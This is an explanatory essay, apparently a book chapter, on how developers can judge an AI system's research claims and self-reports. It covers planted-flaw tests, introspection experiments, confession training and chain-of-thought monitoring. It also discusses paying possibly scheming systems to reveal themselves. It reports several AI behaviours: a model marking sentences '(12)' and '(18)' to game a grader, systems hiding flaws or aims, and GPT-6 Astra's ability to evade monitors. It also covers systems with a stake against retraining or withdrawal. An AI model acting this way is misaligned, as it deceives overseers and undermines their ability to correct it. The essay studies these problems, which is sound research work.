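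| Chance *q* that an honest search finds a flaw | Posterior if *c* = 0.7 | Posterior if *c* = 0.8 | Posterior if *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.45 | just under 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

At this stage the result depends mainly on *q*. If *q* is 0.6 or less, she should reject the method for every value of *c* in her range. Below 0.57, she should reject it even if she is certain that the system is aligned. She would waste effort learning more about the system's motives before she knows that its search was good enough. A statement that the system is 95% sure would not help either, since a trust region would cap it.

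She can't confirm the method has no flaw, but she can check whether the search for flaws would have found one. The logs show which tests the system ran and whether it stopped early. Another AI system can read the report and list what the tests left out. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent's own AI reviewer pointed out that six failed measures did not prove that none would work, but it rejected every draft it saw, so it may reject everything. The developer could also reward a second system for finding a flaw, as in AI debate. Or it could ask the first system to confess to any shortcuts, although she might be unable to check the confession either.

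The most informative check is to put serious flaws into 20 other methods and have the system test those. Suppose it finds 17 of the 20. What this tells her depends on whether it could recognise the planted flaws:

- If it could not, its success rate of 0.85 already reflects any tendency to hide flaws. She can use 0.85 in place of *cq*, which gives a posterior of 0.74. With only 20 methods the true rate could be as low as about 0.64, but that is still high enough for her to adopt the method.
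- If it could, it may have been honest about those flaws only because it knew she would check. The test then measures *q* alone, and she needs *c* to be above 0.67. If *q* is really 0.64, she needs *c* to be above 0.89.

Another problem is that she can plant only the kinds of flaw she knows about. Let *u* be the share of serious flaws that are of other kinds, and suppose the system would find none of them. Even if it could not tell planted flaws from others, 0.85 × (1 − *u*) must exceed 0.57, so *u* must be below about one third. If it could tell them apart and *c* is 0.8, *u* must be below 16%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also see unknown faults as a weakness of automated research, because agents have no target to work towards when no benchmark exists.

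Once she has used the planted flaws to settle *q*, her decision therefore depends mainly on *u*, which no test of the system can measure. She can roughly estimate *u* from the history of earlier methods. Suppose people eventually found 20 serious flaws in those methods, and 5 were of kinds that nobody had been testing for. Her estimate of *u* is then 5/20, or 0.25. This gives her a posterior of 0.54 if the system could not recognise the planted flaws, and 0.47 if it could and *c* is 0.8. Both are too close to one half to justify a firm decision either way.

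She should look for a smaller step. Suppose she can try the method on a small model that she can discard, so that a failure would lose only half as much as a success would gain. She then needs a posterior above 0.33, and both estimates are well above that. She would not have run even this trial on her prior of 0.3 alone, so the report has changed her decision. If a failure would instead lose twice what a success gains, she would need a posterior above 0.67, and both estimates are well below that. She should run the trial and put off full adoption.

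### When the developer is the speaker

If the developer then announces that her method is sound, she becomes the speaker. Customers, investors and regulators become the principals, and she has a stake in what they decide. OpenAI was in this position when it released its manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that the results could help the company before its planned stock-market listing at a reported valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

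OpenAI also decided which results the public would see. The 372 problems are about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it gave the model, and International Business Times Australia says they are the results the company judged significant enough to publish. This selection prevents readers from working out how often the model is right, although it doesn't make a proved theorem any less true. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

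Some of OpenAI's earlier announcements were easier to judge. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing such problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company later said that at least five were probably right and that one it had been confident about was wrong. That admission went against the company's interest, so it deserves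 more weight than the claim of success.

It also matters who does the checking, as it did when the Gujarat plants chose and paid their own auditors. A mathematicians' advisory group, which OpenAI had consulted about the release, has advised AI companies not to choose in advance who sees their results first. It says this practice leads to unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection, as SMARTmania reported in *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The next day OpenAI announced that a committee of five physicists would examine its 1,147-page proof about a theory of particle physics, which the public still could not read. Another group, whose members were unpaid and had signed no confidentiality agreement, was checking a computer science result that OpenAI had already published with a Lean proof. They said their participation did not certify the result.

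Outside evaluators may still depend on the developer. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on its own measurements. METR agreed that the model had not reached the more serious "Critical" threshold, but it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI because cheating had spoiled its own measurement. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it says it accepts no payment for such work, only access to models and free use of them. METR still warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

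## Judge what an AI system reports about itself

A developer who doubts an AI system's research can also ask the system whether it took shortcuts, whether it left anything out, or what it is trying to achieve. She could test its search for flaws in a training method by planting some herself, but she seldom knows the correct answers to questions about the system. She has to doubt its self-knowledge as well as its motives.

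A system's reports about its past conduct are easier to check than its reports about its inner states or aims. Logs show most of what it did, so she can compare them with its account. Its inner states leave traces in its *activations*, the numbers that pass through its network as it works, but researchers can interpret only some of them. No log records its aims, and the system may not know them either, because training can produce a tendency without also producing an accurate description of it.

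Suppose 10% of systems are misaligned, and she asks one of them whether it is. An aligned system says no. A misaligned one says yes only if it knows its own aims and is willing to admit them. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, a "no" lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 7.7%. If each holds 90% of the time, it falls to 2.1%. As with the report of "no serious flaw", only the product of the two probabilities matters, so honesty training does not help with a question the system cannot answer.

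### What systems know about themselves

Researchers can check a model's reports about itself by putting a known state into the model and asking what it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To represent a concept such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about that word and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the concept's representation to its activations partway through the network, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word, named the concept correctly and gave a coherent answer.

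At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

Given these numbers, a positive report is far more informative than a negative one. If the chance of an injection is 50%, a correct report makes it nearly certain, but the absence of one lowers the probability only to 44%. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When it succeeded, it often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up those details.

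The question also indicated what the model should look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model appeared to recognise the injection in 2 of 50 trials. A developer asking about an unknown fault is closer to this second situation, because she cannot tell the system what to look for.

Training affects what a model will report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. Google's Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the part of its activations most closely linked to refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose to 7.3%. The model had apparently learned to deny having thoughts, which hid much of what it could detect.

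The increase in false alarms matters when the state being reported is rare. If only one trial in ten has an injection, a "yes" from the altered model is right about half the time. Before the model had any training in how to respond to people, its answers were useless because it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Injections made the model more likely to say yes when asked about injected thoughts, but also when asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also traced apparent detection to a general shift in a model's answers. But it found that when the researchers intervened in an early layer, the same small model could identify, far more often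 than chance, which of ten sentences they had disturbed. The bias towards "yes" therefore explains some results in small models well, but it is a poor explanation for Lindsey's results.

A model may also detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes this position, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that largely separate parts of the network detect an injection and identify it. A system's report that something is unusual would therefore give a developer reason to investigate, but she should give less weight to the system's explanation.

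None of these experiments tested whether a model can report its aims. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the closest evidence, a study in which researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for each attribute of the options. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlations between reported and actual weights were 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Untrained models could not guess the weights, so the reports contained information about what drove the choices. Still, a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and these models had no reason to hide anything. They may also have learned facts about their preferences during training and later recalled them without introspecting.

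A developer cares more about whether a system's report is right than whether the system looked inward to produce it, but the second question affects whom she should ask. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model can correctly report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Another model that reads the same text can infer the setting equally well, so she might as well ask that model, whose motives are less likely to be in question. The system's own report adds something only if the system has information that outsiders lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on this mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but when models judged grammar, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements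 did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that accurate answers alone often cannot show whether a model looked inward, so researchers also need to trace how the model produced them.

### Training a model to confess

An AI system that can report accurately what it did may still hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honest reports. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer, on request, with a separate report on how well it had followed its instructions. The report lists the instructions, whether the answer met each one, and any doubtful judgements. A second model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for the admission.

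In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count properly, but it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to satisfy the grader. In its confession, it wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those without misconduct. If the model misbehaved half the time, it failed to confess to about 9% of its misconduct, but if it misbehaved a fifth of the time, the share was 22%. OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as unclear instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. In the running case, they reflect a low *q* more than a low *c*.

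A model might learn to write whatever confession the scorer rewards. OpenAI tested this by using a weak scorer for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write answers that exploited the scorer's weaknesses, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its misconduct. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is usually easier to write than a consistent false one. This is plausible for a miscounted sentence, which anyone can check, but less so for a question about the model's aims, where a false account has to fit very little evidence.

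The method also separates the two rewards only during training. Once developers use confessions to decide which models to retrain or withdraw, a system that cares about those decisions has a reason to conceal, just as a debater may not mention a flaw if it wants the developer to adopt the method. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on a small scale. The results are good evidence that training can make a model admit ordinary shortcuts, but only weak evidence that it would make a model reveal a plan it is hiding.

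### Written reasoning is testimony too

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this *chain of thought*, or have another model monitor it, to find out why a model acted as it did. The model produces this text word by word, as it does its answer, and the text can leave out what determined the result even though it looks like a transcript of the model's thinking.

Researchers have shown this by planting hints about the right answer in a prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. People did something similar in experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, confidently giving reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

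Written reasoning is still useful evidence. A system may need to write down the steps of a difficult task to complete it, and a written plan to cheat counts against the system that wrote it. Reasoning that looks innocent is harder to trust because it may leave out misconduct. Suppose 10% of a system's actions involve misconduct, and its reasoning reveals the misconduct 80% of the time. The chance that an action with innocent-looking reasoning is misconduct is then 2.2%. If the reasoning reveals misconduct only 40% of the time, the chance is 6.3%.

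OpenAI reported a change in this direction when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card on a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show its ability to do so, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggested that the risk was mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

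METR had warned that fewer visible faults could mean that a model had learned to avoid detection, and this is harder to rule out when better behaviour comes with less revealing reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that repeats part of its internal computation before it writes anything. Some experts are more worried about later models. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Developers would then lose a source of evidence that is imperfect but often informative.

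### When an admission is credible

A system that admits to being misaligned risks being retrained or withdrawn if its developer believes it, which makes the admission look like a statement against interest. But a system may also admit a fault because the question seems to invite it, or admit a small fault to look honest about larger ones. Rewarding admissions makes them even weaker evidence, because it gives every system a reason to confess.

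Aligned systems may respond to a reward too. One that wants to do good could want the money to give to charity, and one that tends to say what earns rewards might confess to scheming when it hasn't schemed. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems have the hidden aims a developer is looking for. The table shows how reliable confessions from these 1,000 systems are. The first row assumes that 30% of misaligned systems and 1% of the others confess without a reward. The other rows assume that every system confesses for the reward and that the check never rejects a true confession.

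| Arrangement | True confessions accepted | False confessions accepted | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, no check | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Reward, no check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Reward, check rejects 80% of false confessions | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Reward, check rejects 95% of false confessions | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| Reward, check rejects 99% of false confessions | 100 | 9 | 92% |

If the developer rewards confessions without checking them, a confession leaves the probability of misalignment at its starting value of 10%. A check that rejects 80% of false confessions raises the probability to 36%, so most of the systems the developer rewards are still not misaligned. If only 1% of systems were misaligned, the same check would raise the probability to only about 5%.

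A reward can still be worth offering. In the table, it leads all 100 misaligned systems to confess instead of 30, and the check narrows 1,000 suspects to 280. The developer should reward a confession only when it discloses evidence she can check, because the check is what makes it valuable. She might ask for a prompt that reliably triggers the bad behaviour, or for the location of a weakness the system put in her code.

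Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI system that confesses to misalignment must be dishonest, misaligned or poorly informed about its own goals, even if it was paid to confess and nobody has checked the confession. The developer may not know which of these is true.

An AI system's refusal of an offer to confess is informative only if a misaligned system would probably have accepted. For example, if 30% of misaligned systems would accept and no aligned ones would, a refusal lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 7.2%.

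### Paying a system to reveal itself

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that some misaligned systems would accept a deal. These systems hide their aims and sabotage safety work when they can, but have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system can expect a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may have different aims. The system cannot negotiate with a model that does not exist yet, but humans can make it an offer now.

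In Redwood's central example, the developer promises a donation to a foundation that represents the system's interests. In return, the system demonstrates how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging research and reports security weaknesses. Because nobody can verify all of this right away, the foundation holds most of the money until better tools can establish what the system did. Redwood suggests training the system on documents about the deal, so that copies in other conversations know about it. It adds that payment should probably depend on whether the system was scheming and could help, since other systems may accept the deal for no particular reason.

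How much the developer must offer depends on how much the system trusts her. Suppose the system values resources in proportion to their size, and accepting a deal means giving up a 1% chance of controlling all of them. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that she will keep her promise, she must offer more than 2% of all resources. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, she must offer more than 10%, and an offer that large may look like a trick. A system that values each additional unit of resources less than the last would accept much less.

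In May 2025, Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, reported a first attempt to buy such admissions. They offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment and promised more for an unusually important discovery. Each model answered five times. Two of the 14 reported themselves:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash did so once, saying that prompts could lead it to produce biased content that reinforced stereotypes. It asked for tests of its own biases.
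- Gemini 2.5 Pro did so all five times. It said that it made things up, that it could produce propaganda, and that following users' requests could conflict with society's wider goals. It also described its wish for the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. It asked for donations to alignment research.

Finlinson and West accepted the reports as valid but fairly minor and divided the money equally among the six responses. They donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had named. They also ran a standard test of stereotypes on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It scored 68, where 50 means no bias, so the model's report was right in this respect.

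None of this revealed a hidden plan. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic described some of the same faults but did not call them misalignment, so the difference may come from how each company's training defines the word. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the bounty might teach models to present faults in whatever way seemed most compelling, and that false alarms could then make researchers ignore real ones. The developer who pays for the 180 false confessions in the table has this problem.

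In another experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that some offers included up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money worked no better than offering a chance to raise its objection with Fish. A developer may therefore be able to get some admissions without paying, and so without giving every other system a reason to confess.

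### What can prevent a deal

A deal between a developer and an AI system can work only if both sides gain, the system believes the developer's promise, and the developer can rely on the system's promise. A better offer can partly make up for weakness in one of these conditions, but no deal is possible if any of them is completely missing.

The gains from paying an AI system may be smaller than they seem. A research group cannot promise a share of the future on humanity's behalf, and an AI company may lack that authority too. If capabilities advance quickly, a system may only briefly be dangerous enough to be worth paying but still weak enough to prefer payment. The developer may also find a system's aims so repugnant that she won't serve them, whatever the system offers in return.

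Even money already in an account is insecure for an AI system, because AI systems are not legal persons. The developer could take the money back, and the system could not sue. Quick, irreversible payments avoid much of this problem, but they appeal only to a system that wants something it can have soon.

The developer should begin by buying evidence of misalignment, because this carries less risk than buying a promise about the system's behavior. She can check the evidence at once, and only one copy of the system needs to provide it. If the system promises to stop sabotaging alignment research, she may not be able to judge for years whether it has. A promise not to seize power is worth little unless nearly every copy keeps it, including copies that never took part in the conversation.

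A misaligned system may fear that even discussing a deal would reveal its misalignment, because an aligned system would appear to have nothing to offer. The developer could instruct every system to negotiate as if it were misaligned, and to say afterwards that it is aligned unless it wants to accept the deal. Negotiating would then not reveal whether a system is misaligned, and a misaligned system would expose itself only by accepting.

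### Why a system should believe the developer

When the developer offers the system a reward for revealing itself, she becomes the speaker and the system becomes the principal. Her promise is cheap talk, because she wants the system to reveal itself whether or not she intends to keep her promise. The system has good reason to doubt her, since developers control what it sees and remembers and routinely test it with invented situations. If only one such offer in 20 is genuine, the system should accept only if the promised reward is worth more than 20 times what it loses by revealing itself.

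*Being honest with AIs* proposes three remedies. Companies could stop testing models with fake deals or situations that closely resemble real deals. They could choose a string of characters, block outside users from sending it, and never lie to a model when the string appears. They could also promise to compensate systems that end up worse off because they helped people, especially if someone deceived those systems. A system that believed this promise would have a reason to treat offers as genuine even though some were not.

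Redwood thinks companies can still use invented situations to test whether a model would do harm if given the chance. But it objects to one earlier experiment, part of a study of models with hidden behaviours, because the set-up resembled a deal and nobody followed through when the model confessed. Each such experiment saves the researchers a little trouble but makes the next real offer less credible.

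Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these proposals into rules that a company could adopt. The company would put its most important statements to a model between special tags and commit not to deceive the model with anything inside them. It would filter the tags out of users' messages, log every authorised use and publish a compliance report each quarter. It would not make deceptive offers of cooperation to versions of the model that did not know about the policy. It would also keep the weights of deployed models, and records of the situations in which it had deceived them, so that it could compensate them later.

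The draft policy allows false statements between the tags in two cases. They may appear in the text a model first learns from, because that text includes public discussion of the policy. The company may also use them to test models that might have to withstand any possible input, if it has trained those models not to trust the tags. Forethought presents the policy as a rough draft and leaves open how firmly each part would bind the company and how the company could change it.

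Tags need not spoil tests that work only if a system cannot tell them from real work. The company would use tags rarely, and the draft says that a model should not take their absence as a sign of deception. If the company also began to tag ordinary instructions, a misaligned system could take a missing tag as a sign of a test and behave well.

The system has to learn about the policy from the company it doubts, which is a harder problem. Redwood and Forethought hope that public discussion will help, because a capable model might recognise that so much varied material would be hard to fake. Cryptography offers limited help, because a model would probably need outside tools to verify a signature, and the company could tamper with those tools. Researchers can also train false beliefs into a model directly, and Forethought is unsure what rules should apply to that. The draft's compliance officer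 would work for the company, as Gujarat's auditors once worked for the plants they inspected. The system could instead trust an independent auditor, or a foundation that already held the money.

### Objections to making deals

Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood, argues in Transformer that it doesn't matter whether a system has inner experiences, as long as its behaviour responds to what people offer. She is replying to the many people who find such deals a confused idea because it is unclear whether AI systems want anything. A responsive system is enough for an experiment that compares behaviour with and without a reward, but a long-term promise also requires the system to keep pursuing roughly the same things in other conversations.

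Transformer also describes how payment could encourage the behaviour it is meant to reveal. A model that learns of a $5,000 reward for each proof of past scheming might scheme, keep the proof and sell it. A developer could pay only for conduct before the offer, but later models would learn from the precedent. She could reduce the temptation by making one payment for full disclosure instead of paying per item, and by keeping that payment below what a system could expect to earn by behaving well.

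Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that a successful deal may still be a bad bargain for the system. Once it reveals itself, its developers may alter it or never deploy it, and it loses whatever it might have achieved. He favours giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they have something to gain by cooperating. Pan thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not strictly necessary. Redwood proposes compensating systems for the harm they suffer as a result of helping, which answers part of Salib's point if money can replace what the system loses.

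Others object that companies need to keep using deception because so many safety tests rely on it. The proposed policies would prohibit only a small part of it, but Redwood admits that it could not find a precise rule for which invented situations are too close to a real deal.

Pan also asks developers not to train their models to refuse deals from trusted parties. Gemma's learned denials hid most of the injections it could detect, and a trained refusal could likewise hide a system's willingness to confess. A developer who had trained every model to refuse such deals would learn nothing from a model's refusal.
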